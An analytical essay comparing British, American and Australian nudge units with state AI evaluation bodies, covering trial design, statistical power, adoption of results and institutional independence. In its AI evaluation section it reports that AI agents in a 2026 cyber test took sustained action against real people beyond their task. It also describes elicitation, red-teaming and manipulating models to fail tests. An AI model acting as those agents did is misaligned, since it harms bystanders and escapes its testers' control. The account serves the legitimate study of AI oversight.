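# What the history of government nudge units suggests for state AI evaluation bodies

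## What nudge units and state AI evaluation bodies do

Nudge units are small government teams that redesign parts of public services, most often letters, forms and messages, and run experiments to see whether the changes affect what people do. The British government set up the first in 2010, and other countries followed. State AI evaluation bodies are government organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. Britain also set up the first of these, in 2023.

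Nudge units and AI evaluation bodies differ mainly in whose work they test. A nudge unit tests the government's own letters and forms, and its client is the department that sends them. An AI evaluation body tests a private company's product, usually with the company's consent. After a bad result, a department only has to change its letter, but a company may have to delay a launch. The company can also influence whether the testers see its next model.

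### Nudges and the teams that test them

A nudge alters behaviour by changing how an organisation presents a choice, without bans or notable financial incentives. The idea comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*. *Australian Government Establishes 'Nudge Unit'* (Daily Research News Online, 2015) summarises the book's theory as the view that people's habits can change without government regulation. Text messages about unpaid court fines are a typical nudge. *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a guide to policy experiments from the British nudge unit by Haynes, Service and colleagues, describes two trials of these messages. The first compared no message, a standard reminder, and reminders that gave the person's name, the amount owed or both. In the second, with 3,633 people, a text containing the recipient's name made payment more likely and raised the average value of repayments by over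 30 percent.

In practice, nudging and regulation overlap. BETA, the Australian government's nudge unit, noted in a slide presentation that nudges were originally supposed to preserve choice, but that it and others now work with many that involve regulating businesses. One BETA project shaped an energy regulator's guideline on bills, under which customers receive a message when they could save money by switching plans.

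David Cameron and Nick Clegg set up the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) in 10 Downing Street when they were prime minister and deputy prime minister, according to *Finding the 'unicorns'* by BIT's chief executive, Halpern (2019). The team started with seven people, became a part-private company in 2014, and has belonged wholly to the innovation charity Nesta since December 2021. By then, according to Nesta, BIT had over 250 staff and had run more than 700 randomised trials.

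The US federal team, the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), grew out of an Obama-era initiative in 2015 (FedScoop, *GSA office tasked with data-based solutions is growing up*). It sits in the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of the government, and its staff includes federal employees as well as fellows and academics on loan from universities. It was still recruiting in June 2026, when its listed work included an evaluation of generative AI chat tools (OES, *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!*, 2026).

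The Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government (BETA) opened in 2016 in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. *Starting a behavioural insights team* (Ball, Hiscox and Oliver, 2017) describes it as working more like a consultancy than an advisory body, on projects that partner agencies select and help to fund. BETA (2026) reports that it completed more than 150 projects in its first ten years.

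### A nudge trial from start to finish

All three teams favour the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a new treatment or to a control group that gets the usual one, then compares the outcomes. Haynes and colleagues explain that without a control group, it is hard to tell a policy's effect from the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. If a government launches a back-to-work scheme during a boom, many participants will find jobs anyway. If people volunteer for the scheme, they will probably be keener to work than those who don't. Assigning people by chance deals with both problems because the groups then differ systematically only in the treatment they receive.

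A trial for the US Treasury shows the whole sequence. The department's Debt Management Services collects overdue non-tax debts that people owe to federal agencies. To get more people to pay, it worked with the team that became OES to rewrite its standard collection letter. The new version addressed people by name instead of by debt number, put the total owed in the opening line, listed one postal address instead of several, and gave a shorter web address for paying online. It also said that 91 percent of Americans pay their debts on time. That line drew on British tax trials, which *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) later reported in full.

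Between October 2013 and March 2014, the trial randomly assigned the old letter or the new one to 21,305 people who owed money to six agencies. The team checked 30 and 60 days after posting who had paid, who had called and who had paid through the government's website. The Office of Evaluation Sciences found no difference in overall payment rates or in calls. The new letter did increase online payment. Of the people who got it, 2.16 percent paid through the website, compared with 1.49 percent of those who got the old letter, a difference of 0.67 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.04).

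According to the General Services Administration's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025), OES staff now write down the planned analysis for such comparisons in advance, colleagues outside the project review the methods, and a second analyst redoes the calculations from the raw data.

The Treasury trial found no statistically clear effect on overall payment, but this null result does not prove that the effect was zero. How much we can learn from it depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. People made some payment within 30 days on about 6 percent of the debts. At that rate, a trial of 21,305 people in two equal groups has roughly a four in five chance of detecting a rise of 0.9 percentage points, but only about a one in seven chance of detecting a rise of 0.3. The new letter may therefore have helped a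 little, but it almost certainly did not produce anything like the five-point gain of the best letter in the first British tax trial.

Null results can save a lot of money. In 2003 the British Department for Work and Pensions tried extra support for people on incapacity benefit, at an average cost of £1,400, and a randomised trial found that it did no better than the existing support.

### A model evaluation from start to finish

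A model evaluation is a set of tests that measures what an AI model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves. For example, an evaluation might test whether a new model could help someone break into computer systems. The fullest public account of the process is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes how the British body worked in its first year. Some details have since changed.

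Before the testers see the model, they draw up a risk model, which describes the steps by which a capability could lead to harm. They use it to choose tasks, scoring rules and baselines (the scores of human experts, novices or earlier models on the same tasks). They also outline the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. The institute compares this to preregistration, which means fixing a study's design before the data come in. This preparation serves the same purpose as the OES analysis plan, and it is also practical because a company may be about to launch.

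Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission to test a model before its public release. Besides an early copy of the product, the institute asks for a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, the means to train the model further, and conversations with the company's own testers. How much of this it gets depends on the company.

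Testing then has three tiers. The first consists of automated tests, including question sets that a second model grades against experts' marking schemes, and "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying or surprising scores trigger a second tier, which lasts one to two weeks and involves more manual work and some probing by specialists. The third tier can last several weeks and includes full expert red-teaming, where specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. It sometimes also includes human uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung describe these studies as "akin to randomised control trials". Participants might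 be novices or computer science undergraduates.

Throughout, the testers work on elicitation, which means getting the model to do as much as it can. They rewrite prompts, train the model on similar tasks, look for ways round its safeguards and give it software tools. They keep the tasks they practise on separate from those they score, because otherwise the result would overstate the model's ability. At the end they report to the developer, if possible before release, so that it can strengthen its safeguards. The findings also help the government judge the risk and decide whether to step in. Ilott and Leung, who led the institute at the time, write that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

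In an AI evaluation, a null result means that the test found no sign of the capability or behaviour sought. Confidence in that result depends largely on elicitation, the effort to draw out what the system can do, much as confidence in a nudge trial's result depends on sample size. A letter trial estimates an average effect over thousands of people, and adding more people makes the estimate more precise. A capability test looks for the upper limit of one system, and adding more easy questions will not reveal a skill that only a better prompt or better tools would bring out. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before its results came close to what a determined attacker could achieve. It also said that someone might manipulate a model to fail particular tests.

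A null result is also good news for an AI developer when a test finds no dangerous capability, whereas a nudge unit's client gains nothing it can announce when a new letter makes no difference.

Model tests carry a risk with no real counterpart in letter trials. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute had given internet access took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring runs in real time and resumed most of its evaluations, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

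### The AI evaluation bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own count it has over 100 technical staff, and some of the senior ones came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

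The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The American arrangement is also formally voluntary, under a framework that the White House completed in summer 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In October 2026 AISI named among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be CAISI under a new name.

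By late 2024 ten such bodies belonged to an international network, and France and Japan each have one. Unlike the others, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines.

### What a comparison can support

Leaving the EU aside, nudge units and state AI evaluation bodies are alike mostly in their position. Each is a small group of specialists in a large administration. It produces test results, and somebody else decides what to do about them. It also depends on the willingness of the people it tests, which is not guaranteed even inside government. An official at the General Services Administration told the agency's assessors that some colleagues were reluctant to work with OES because they feared a new team would pass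 judgement on their programme. AISI says in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers. The two groups are less alike in their closeness to power. BIT started in the prime minister's office and BETA sits in the prime minister's department, whereas AISI is part of an ordinary ministry and CAISI is part of a standards agency.

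Bodies in similar positions may come under similar pressures, so the history of nudge units can suggest which pressures state AI evaluation bodies might face. For example, a team that needs volunteers has a reason not to embarrass them. We can then check whether the same conditions exist in AI testing and look for signs that the pressure is affecting it.

The history of nudge units is not enough to measure a probability. Nobody randomly assigned nudge units to governments, so there is no control group, and the few cases are not independent. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that BIT influenced all the later units, and AISI has often helped other countries set up their own AI bodies. If three nudge units went the same way, two may simply have copied the first. The AI bodies are also young. BIT left government four years after it was founded and came under a single owner after eleven, while AISI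 turned three only in November 2026, so the fact that AISI is still inside government is very weak evidence that it will stay there.

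## How nudge units gained influence

A nudge unit can have several kinds of influence. A strong reputation leads ministers to keep the unit going and other governments to copy it. Officials may also adopt its work, by continuing to use a new letter or message after the trial has ended. Finally, the unit may affect major policy in areas such as pensions, health or employment. BIT, the British unit, had a strong reputation within two years. When researchers measured adoption in American cities a decade later, just over a quarter of the tested changes had been kept. The effect on major policy is still hard to determine.

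### The bargain of 2010

BIT's director, David Halpern, had earlier tried to bring behavioural ideas into policy while working in Tony Blair's strategy unit. The journalist John Whitfield recounts that Halpern was set back when a paper on obesity led to newspaper headlines about a coming "fat tax". By 2010, however, *Nudge* had become required reading for many Conservatives in opposition, including David Cameron, according to a case study by the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works on government reform.

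The Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2010–11* (2011) sets out the terms on which Cameron's government created the team. It had until July 2012 to transform two major areas of policy, spread understanding of behavioural approaches across government, and achieve at least a tenfold return on its own cost. It would then face a "sunset review" and close unless it had met these objectives. Owain Service, then its deputy director, explains in Nesta's *The Behavioural Insights Team and randomised controlled trials* that the team applied its own theory to itself by making closure the default, since people tend to stay with the default option.

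In return, BIT got unusual access for a team of eight. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, chaired its steering board, which met every quarter and agreed the team's priorities. The team met regularly with Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, and took commissions from the offices of the prime minister and his deputy. It also helped run 11 half-day seminars on behavioural ideas for 400 senior officials from 18 departments. A department's top official chaired each seminar, which must have encouraged attendance.

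BIT's first priorities were public health, consumer policy and energy efficiency. During the team's first year, its steering board also wanted it to work on crime and on fraud, debt and error, and in early 2011 the team moved staff to those areas. The work on debt proved very important because the team could show its results in pounds.

The Behavioural Insights Team passed its 2012 review. Its *Annual update 2011-2012* (2012) reported that it had met all its objectives, saved about 22 times its cost and identified measures that would save at least £300 million over the next five years. The prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary gave the team two more years and allowed it to take paying clients. Service later wrote, however, that the team had passed with "two As and a B", missing the third A because it had not completely transformed whole policy areas.

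The financial return is harder to judge than these figures suggest. Service puts it at more than 100 times the team's cost and the Centre for Public Impact puts it at 30 times, but neither they nor the 2012 update shows a calculation. The people who made the decision also held the offices that had sponsored the team from the start. The government announced in its press release, *Government's nudge unit goes global*, that the unit had identified savings of at least £300 million since 2010. Only the notes at the end made clear that most or all of these savings had not yet been made.

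### The tax letters

BIT's best-known early work was with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. In February 2011 they began testing new reminder letters on about 140,000 overdue debts worth £290 million. By April, letters telling people that most of their neighbours had already paid, and that tax funded local services, had done better than the usual letters by around 15 percentage points.

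BIT estimated that using the best letters nationally would raise £30 million a year in extra revenue and bring forward another £160 million by about six weeks. The £30 million depended on tax collectors using the time they saved to chase other debts. At 3 percent, the interest rate HMRC charged on late tax, having the £160 million six weeks early would be worth only about £550,000. BIT nevertheless wrote that the trial could pay for the team 50 times over "through greater cash flow and reduced costs".

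Hallsworth and colleagues later published two further trials in full. The first, in August 2011, involved 101,471 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who had missed a payment deadline and owed between £400 and £100,000. HMRC randomly assigned them to six groups. One received the standard reminder letter, and the other five received the same letter with a short message added after the first sentence. The researchers looked at who had paid something within 23 days, because a second reminder could arrive after that and affect the comparison. A year later they ran a similar trial with 119,527 people and 13 messages. In that trial, about a third of those who got the standard letter paid within 23 days.

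The table gives the main results, as the rise in the share of people paying compared with the standard letter.

| Message added to the reminder | 2011 trial | 2012 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Most people in the UK pay their tax on time | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Nine in ten people pay on time, and you are in the small minority who have not | 5.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Tax pays for services such as health, roads and schools | 1.6 points | not tested |
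| Most people in your area pay on time, and most with a debt like yours have now paid | not tested | 5.0 points |
| We are charging you interest on this amount | not tested | 3.9 points |
| Details of ways to pay | not tested | 3.2 points |

These are good trials. The samples were large, HMRC's own records showed who had paid, and the most effective message from 2011 worked again in 2012. The 2011 groups differed somewhat by chance in debt size and gender, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. But the best appeals to what other people do worked only slightly better than the sentence about interest, which plainly stated the cost of paying late.

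It is less clear how much extra money the messages raised. Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that they brought forward £4.9 million in payments in 2011 and £9.3 million in 2012. They could not tell how much of this HMRC would never have received otherwise, because everyone in both trials got a letter of some kind. In 2012, even the most effective messages sped up payment by less than three days on average.

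The largest effect in these trials was also only about a third of the 15 points that BIT had announced for the February 2011 letters. The trials are not strictly comparable, since the earlier one tested a new set of letters on first-time debtors, who may respond more. But BIT and the government were still using the 15-point figure in September 2012, a year after the first of the two later trials.

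### Why departments came round

HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions already had a long history of running controlled trials when BIT began its own, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *The What Works Team supporting the rise of experimental government* (2018). BIT's trials were attractive mainly because they were quick and cheap. HMRC had to send reminders anyway and already recorded who paid, so testing a new sentence cost very little. The results came within weeks and were measured in money, which any finance director understands. HMRC could easily drop a sentence that did not work.

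Other departments soon had their own savings estimates. The Courts Service expected text messages about unpaid fines to save £30 million a year and avoid 150,000 visits from bailiffs. In February 2012 BIT published eight trials on fraud, error and debt, which it expected to save more than £70 million a year in total. These figures were forecasts for a national rollout, but a department deciding whether to work with BIT had little to lose by trying.

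The trials also won over some of the people best placed to criticise the team. In May 2011 Ben Goldacre, who wrote a column on bad science for the *Guardian*, proposed replacing BIT with a policy trials unit. He expected BIT to make too much of a few findings from behavioural economics. Two months later BIT announced that it would test some of its energy-saving ideas in randomised trials, and Goldacre wrote that he had been "cornered into saying something nice about a government". By summer 2012 he had co-authored *Test, Learn, Adapt*, the team's guide to running trials.

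The political scientist Peter John, in *Policy entrepreneurship in UK central government*, treats BIT as a "change agent", a small group that gets new ideas into a cautious organisation by finding powerful sponsors and working around the usual procedures. He compares it to a "skunkworks", a term that comes from the separate unit where Lockheed developed a jet fighter during the Second World War. He takes seven conditions that help such groups succeed from management studies, and finds that BIT met five: little hierarchy, senior champions, low staff turnover, some freedom from short-term targets, and a fairly long time to prove itself. It lacked separate funding and its own physical space.

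John also credits the combination of Halpern and Service, as well as politics. BIT was cheap, it handled the media well, and the coalition government needed good news. The article version of *Policy entrepreneurship in UK central government* also credits BIT's skill at forming alliances and its good relationships with experts.

John's account is convincing as a description, but a single case is not enough to tell which of the conditions mattered. "Freedom from short-term targets" is also a generous description of a team with two years to earn back ten times its cost, and John was not a detached observer, since he sat on BIT's academic advisory group. His comparison with France is still helpful. The behavioural scientist Olivier Oullier advised the French prime minister's strategy centre, but the role did not continue under President Hollande. A government can drop a single adviser more easily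 than a team with clients in several departments.

### How the model spread abroad

The United States took up nudging independently of BIT. According to *Applying Nudge to Public Health Policy*, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, then under Cass Sunstein, worked with departments from 2009 to 2012 to introduce policies based on behavioural research. Britain contributed the specialist team that runs randomised trials. *Behavioural insights teams in practice* (Ball and Head, 2020) lists such teams in countries as different as Canada, Japan, Peru and Saudi Arabia.

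Other governments copied BIT, and BIT also actively sold its model. In 2012 the government of New South Wales, Australia, became one of its first paying clients, and a member of the team went to work there for a year. BIT left government in 2014 and had quadrupled in size by 2015, when it was helping to set up units in Australia and Singapore, according to the Civil Service's *Behavioural insights give policy a nudge* (2015). That year it also opened a North American office, partly to support What Works Cities, a programme that helps mid-sized American cities use evidence.

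The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathered data from 60 nudge units for its first report, in 2017. Its *Mapping the global behavioural insights community* reports that by spring 2023 it knew of more than 300 institutions in 63 countries that applied behavioural science to public policy, over 200 of them inside government. About half of the units had opened in the previous five years, so the number did grow, but the two totals are not a fair measure of how much, because the 60 were only the units that took part in a survey and the 300 include bodies outside government. The later units are often organised differently from BIT. Of 83 institutions that described their structure, 24 percent were central teams serving the whole government, as BIT had been, while 37 percent belonged to a single department or agency.

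A good reputation can spread without anyone rechecking the evidence for it. *Applying Nudge to Public Health Policy* repeats the claim that BIT saved 22 times its cost, citing BIT's own annual update. It describes these savings as a "tremendous success" and calls the BIT approach the gold standard for nudge units worldwide.

### What American cities did with the results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined whether officials keep the nudges that work and drop the rest, as they would if evidence were the main source of a nudge unit's influence. It followed up 73 randomised trials, including the unsuccessful ones, that 30 American cities had run with BIT's North American office between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a letter, postcard or email meant to get people to, for example, pay an overdue bill, register a business or turn up for a police entrance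 exam.

These changes should have been easy to adopt, because they were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with any legal or political objections before the trials began. The researchers spent a year from March 2021 contacting the departments involved and got an answer about every trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions at any time after the trial.

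Cities had adopted a nudge in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted a nudge 30 percent of the time when it had produced a statistically clear improvement, and 25 percent of the time when the improvement was too small to be clear or the nudge had done no better, or even worse, than the old version. These percentages imply that about half of the 20 adopted nudges had no clear evidence that they worked better than the old version.

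*The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Jason Collins, 2024) concludes that a nudge with a negative result is almost as likely to be adopted as one with a positive result. The percentages support this conclusion, but cities seem to have paid some attention to the findings. Adoption rose from 17 percent among the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent among the third with the largest, though with so few trials this difference could be due to chance. When cities had tested several versions and kept one, they chose the most effective in five cases out of six. A city can also reasonably keep a clearer letter with no proven benefit if it costs nothing, although the trial then has little to do with the decision.

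Whether a city was already sending the message mattered much more. Cities adopted the nudge in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing message (67 percent), but in only 6 of the 52 that introduced a new one (12 percent). The new messages that cities dropped included some of the most effective nudges in the study. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter every month only has to change the text, whereas one that created a letter for the trial has to find the staff and budget to start sending it again.

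Cities did not choose at random which messages would be new, so something else could explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as large among trials within the same city, and it remained after controlling for the policy area, the size of the effect and whether the message went out on paper or online. Before seeing the results, 118 people, including researchers and nudge unit staff, predicted an overall adoption rate of 32 percent, which was close. But they expected a gap of only 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, and the actual gap was 55.

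The low adoption rate limited the gains from nudging. If cities had adopted every effective nudge, and the effects had lasted, the outcomes they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 0.9. When asked what would help them adopt successful nudges, city employees gave a high rating to their leaders making it a priority and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

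The findings also help to explain BIT's early success in Britain. HMRC would have sent reminders anyway, so better wording could be added to an existing process. BIT wrote in its first annual update that small changes to letters and forms were powerful partly because they became built into a process and so persisted. BIT also had the attention of senior leaders, which the American city employees said they needed. The study's 27 percent figure does not include some wider effects, such as a few cities using the same ideas in other messages or going on to run their own trials.

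### Small wins and larger policy

Much of the evidence fits the sceptical view that nudge units won their standing by being cheap and producing visible successes on small questions. BIT's reputation rested heavily on reminders about tax and fines, and its financial claims went beyond what the trials could show. Its American office kept adding partner cities, eventually more than 50, although most of the nudges it tested there did not last. Some critics go further and argue that nudges took attention away from larger reforms. Elizabeth Linos, who co-wrote the city study, does not share that view, but she wrote for the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) that governments must move beyond one-off demonstration projects.

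Halpern replies that the small wins opened the way to bigger things. In *Jess Bowie meets the founding director of the Behavioural Insights Team* (Bowie, 2023), he said that BIT's most important role was as a "Trojan horse" for rigorous testing in the heart of government. He can point to the What Works centres, which gather evidence on what is effective in fields such as education and policing, and to BIT's plans in 2012 for a £200 million trial of support for small businesses. The argument has some force, but departments were running trials before BIT existed, so the team can take credit only for making them more common and fashionable.

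BIT's work in jobcentres is the best example of a small trial growing into something larger. Advisers used to ask unemployed people what they had done to look for work in the past week. BIT had them ask instead what people planned to do in the coming week, and when and how. The team tried this in one jobcentre in Loughton, Essex, then introduced it in stages across the county as a larger trial. The government later extended it nationwide, reaching 2.4 million jobseekers a year, and Halpern reports that it got people back to work two to four days sooner. If that effect held up nationally, the modest gain per person would add up to a large total.

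Early publicity overstated even this result. Research Live's *The behavioural insight hothouse* reported that people in the Loughton group were 15 to 20 percent more likely than the control group to be back in work after 13 weeks. In 2019 Halpern described a trial in Moldova in which jobseekers were about 5 percent more likely to be off benefits after three months, and said this effect was similar to Loughton's or slightly better.

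Halpern also claims at least half a dozen policy "unicorns", each with an impact of more than £1 billion, in areas including pensions, energy use, tax and sugary drinks. He credits these to behavioural science in general, which is much easier to defend than crediting them to nudge units. The US Pension Protection Act, for example, encouraged automatic enrolment in pensions in the mid-2000s, before any government had a nudge unit. He counts a policy if it would have been very unlikely to happen without a major push from behavioural science. But national policies like these have no control group, so whether one meets this test depends on whose account of the decision one believes. BIT's first annual update had the same difficulty. It listed a voluntary agreement with food companies to reduce salt, which BIT expected to save around 4,500 lives a year, but gave no estimate of how many of those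 lives depended on BIT.

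## Who controlled the nudge units

BIT could propose any trial, but it could change a tax letter only if HMRC agreed to send the new version. Every nudge unit depended in this way on other people's decisions. Four of these decisions matter most for a unit's independence: which question it studies, whether it gets access to data and people, who pays for it, and whether it stays open.

| Control | BIT in government, 2010 to 2014 | OES | BETA |
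|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | A board under the Cabinet Secretary, with commissions from the prime minister's and deputy prime minister's offices | Partner agencies, though OES can decline | Partner agencies |
| Who grants access | The department running the service | The agency holding the data | Partner agencies |
| Who pays | The Cabinet Office, joined by paying clients from 2012 | Mostly partner agencies | The prime minister's department and partner agencies |
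| Who can close the unit | The prime minister and Cabinet Secretary | The General Services Administration and the White House | The government of the day |

### Questions, access and money

The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) mostly works on questions that agencies bring to it. Amira Choueiki Boland, then its deputy director, told FedScoop that agencies arrive with a priority and her team looks for the root cause of the problem. OES can turn projects down, and its list of services for fiscal 2023 included conditions for accepting one, including a large enough sample, data that the agency already collects or easily could, and a partner willing to act on the results and share them.

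The last condition is sensible, but it means that OES tests only the programmes of agencies that are open to testing. An agency that fears a bad result can avoid being tested without outsiders knowing.

Senior officials also shape the questions studied inside OES's parent agency, the General Services Administration. When the agency's assessors interviewed 13 people in spring 2025, officials said one of their main roles was to guide evidence work towards what leaders needed. OES completed 21 evaluations of the agency's programmes between fiscal 2022 and 2025, of which 13 were descriptive and only four measured outcomes or impact.

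The stated priorities of the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) have changed with the president. Under Joe Biden, OES led ten evaluations of pandemic recovery programmes with equity goals, described in its *Learning What Works to Build an Equitable Recovery*. An older profile of OES on a recruitment site also lists equity and access to benefits among its priority areas. On its 2026 home page, OES instead mentions government efficiency, improper payments and support for veterans. The wording may have changed more than the work. In Donald Trump's first term, OES was already testing emails to people leaving the military, and in June 2026 its listed projects still included one on a suicide and crisis helpline.

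A trial on the federal government's jobs website shows that access matters as much as the choice of question. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the site, wanted more applicants to give their demographic details. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The US Office of Evaluation Sciences Releases 2016-2017 Results*, OES randomly assigned over 2.5 million users to four versions of the form. Users had to either opt in to giving the details or opt out, and saw either the usual explanation or a simpler one. The opt-out version with the simpler explanation worked best. OES designed the trial, but the Office of Personnel Management owned the website and the data and decided whether to adopt the new form, which it quickly did.

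Partner agencies also pay for most of the work. In August 2021 the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) put the average cost of a year's work on one evaluation at $120,000 to $150,000. OES's publication rules limit an agency's power to suppress a result it dislikes, but the agency can decline to commission another evaluation. BETA's partners have similar leverage.

After the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) left government in 2014, ministers could stop hiring it but could no longer close it on their own. BIT reports that it has since expanded to eight countries, so losing one client became less dangerous.

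The assessors call OES "quasi-independent", noting that its staff are outsiders to the programmes they study and that it has internal checks on methods and results. These safeguards help protect its findings from interference, but they don't give OES any say over which programmes are evaluated.

### Did nudge units study the wrong questions?

Ministers and departments that choose a unit's questions can keep it away from awkward subjects without interfering in any trial. Two members of BIT's academic advisory board, George Loewenstein and Nick Chater, came to believe that behavioural scientists as a whole had been working on the wrong questions. Loewenstein told Bittel, in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, that after meeting at a retreat in Westminster in December 2013, he and Chater found that they both admired BIT but had growing doubts about nudging.

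Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish two ways of looking at a social problem. In the "i-frame", the cause is individual weakness, and the solution is to help people choose better, for example with calorie labels. In the "s-frame", the cause is the system of rules and institutions, and the solution is to change it through taxes (on sugar, for example), regulation, public provision or similar measures. Chater and Loewenstein include their own earlier research among the work that relied too heavily on the i-frame.

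They argue that individual measures often achieve little even when people respond to them. In a Swiss trial, energy suppliers put customers on a more expensive green tariff unless they opted out, and over 85 percent of individuals stayed on it for years. But this mostly changed which customers were counted as using the existing green electricity, and did not immediately produce any more of it.

Their larger worry is that small measures reduce support for big ones. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people who heard about a possible green energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they had done to save energy also became less supportive of a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein cite a review of many studies that found a similar but small effect on support for policy.

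The preference for randomised trials may push in the same direction. A government can send two versions of a letter to different taxpayers, but it can rarely give half the population a different pension system. If officials regard trials as the best evidence, they will have better evidence about letters than about reforms. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Irreparable Damage Being Done to Federal Policy Research and Evaluation* (2025), a former evaluator makes the related complaint that the most reliable methods have drawn attention to the reforms least likely to work.

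Finally, Chater and Loewenstein argue that some industries benefit when problems are treated as matters of individual behaviour. BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. Food companies talk about personal responsibility and exercise while lobbying over the rules that affect their products. Chater and Loewenstein think researchers and companies ended up promoting the same view for different reasons, and they do not accuse behavioural scientists of knowingly taking part.

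Practitioners have replied that this misrepresents their aims. A 2010 report by the Cabinet Office and the Institute for Government, which fed into the creation of BIT, presented behavioural science as an addition to conventional policy, not a replacement for laws. Practitioners also say that they advise on policy at an early stage, where their work leaves less of a public trace than a trial does. On obesity, for example, they used evidence about the food environment to argue that telling people to exercise would not be enough. Sunstein (2023), in *Conspiracy Theory*, points out that American officials have also used behavioural science to design taxes, subsidies, and mandates for fuel economy and energy efficiency.

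*Where next for behavioral public policy?* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) contrasts two competing views of why social problems last. On the "good faith" view, everyone would like to solve the problem but nobody knows how, so testing is very useful. On the "conflictual" view, the solution is fairly clear but powerful groups block it, so a unit that takes its questions from ministers may never get to study the measures that matter most.

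Nudge units' trials fit Chater and Loewenstein's description quite well. BIT made its name with letters and text messages, and its trials in American cities were mostly similar. But much of this work had nothing to do with protecting an industry. No company obviously gains when people pay their tax sooner, and Chater and Loewenstein approve of making government easier to deal with. Their criticism applies better to public health and energy efficiency, which were among BIT's first priorities. BIT's salt agreement with food companies is a mixed case, because it aimed to change the food rather than the shopper but left the companies free to refuse.

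The units' work outside trials better supports the practitioners' view. BETA helped shape a regulator's rules on energy bills, and Halpern counts the tax on sugary drinks among the successes of behavioural science. Britain introduced that tax in 2018, eight years after it set up BIT, so having a nudge unit did not rule out systemic reform.

It is much harder to show that nudge units delayed reform, since that would require finding a tax or regulation that ministers were ready to adopt and then dropped because a nudge was available. The carbon tax experiments measured support for a policy. One included policymakers, but none observed a government making a decision. Loewenstein and his colleagues also found that the nudge stopped reducing support for the tax once people learned how little the nudge would achieve. If so, publishing small effects honestly would remove some of the danger that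 nudges delay reform.

The industry examples have a similar weakness. BP's calculator appeared six years before BIT, and the American packaging industry was blaming litter on individuals in the 1970s. These campaigns show that companies like explanations that hold individuals responsible, but not that companies chose what nudge units studied. Private influence on researchers is still a reasonable concern, and Bright, Parry and Thoma treat it as a system-level problem in *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*.

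### Two British disputes

In spring 2013 the *Guardian* reported that jobcentres were asking unemployed people to complete an online questionnaire from BIT called My Strengths. Bloggers had found that it gave people the same list of strengths however they answered. Some claimants were told they could lose their benefits if they did not complete it. The American institute behind the original test then objected that BIT was using a version that had failed scientific validation.

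BIT was responsible for choosing the questionnaire. Its jobcentre trial in Loughton included exercises on personal strengths, meant to build the confidence of people who had been out of work for some time. BIT did not have the same responsibility for the threat to benefits, because jobcentres answered to the Department for Work and Pensions. BIT needed the department's permission to reach jobseekers and did not control what staff told them. The Loughton results could not show whether the questionnaire helped anyone, because the trial changed several things at once.

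The second dispute began in March 2020, when the government still owned part of BIT. Halpern told the BBC that Britain would want to "cocoon" vulnerable people until the rest of the population had reached herd immunity. In the same week the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that people might tire of restrictions if they began too early. Critics linked the two remarks and blamed the nudge unit for the delay in locking down. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter, which Chater helped to organise, asking the government for its evidence on "behavioural fatigue".

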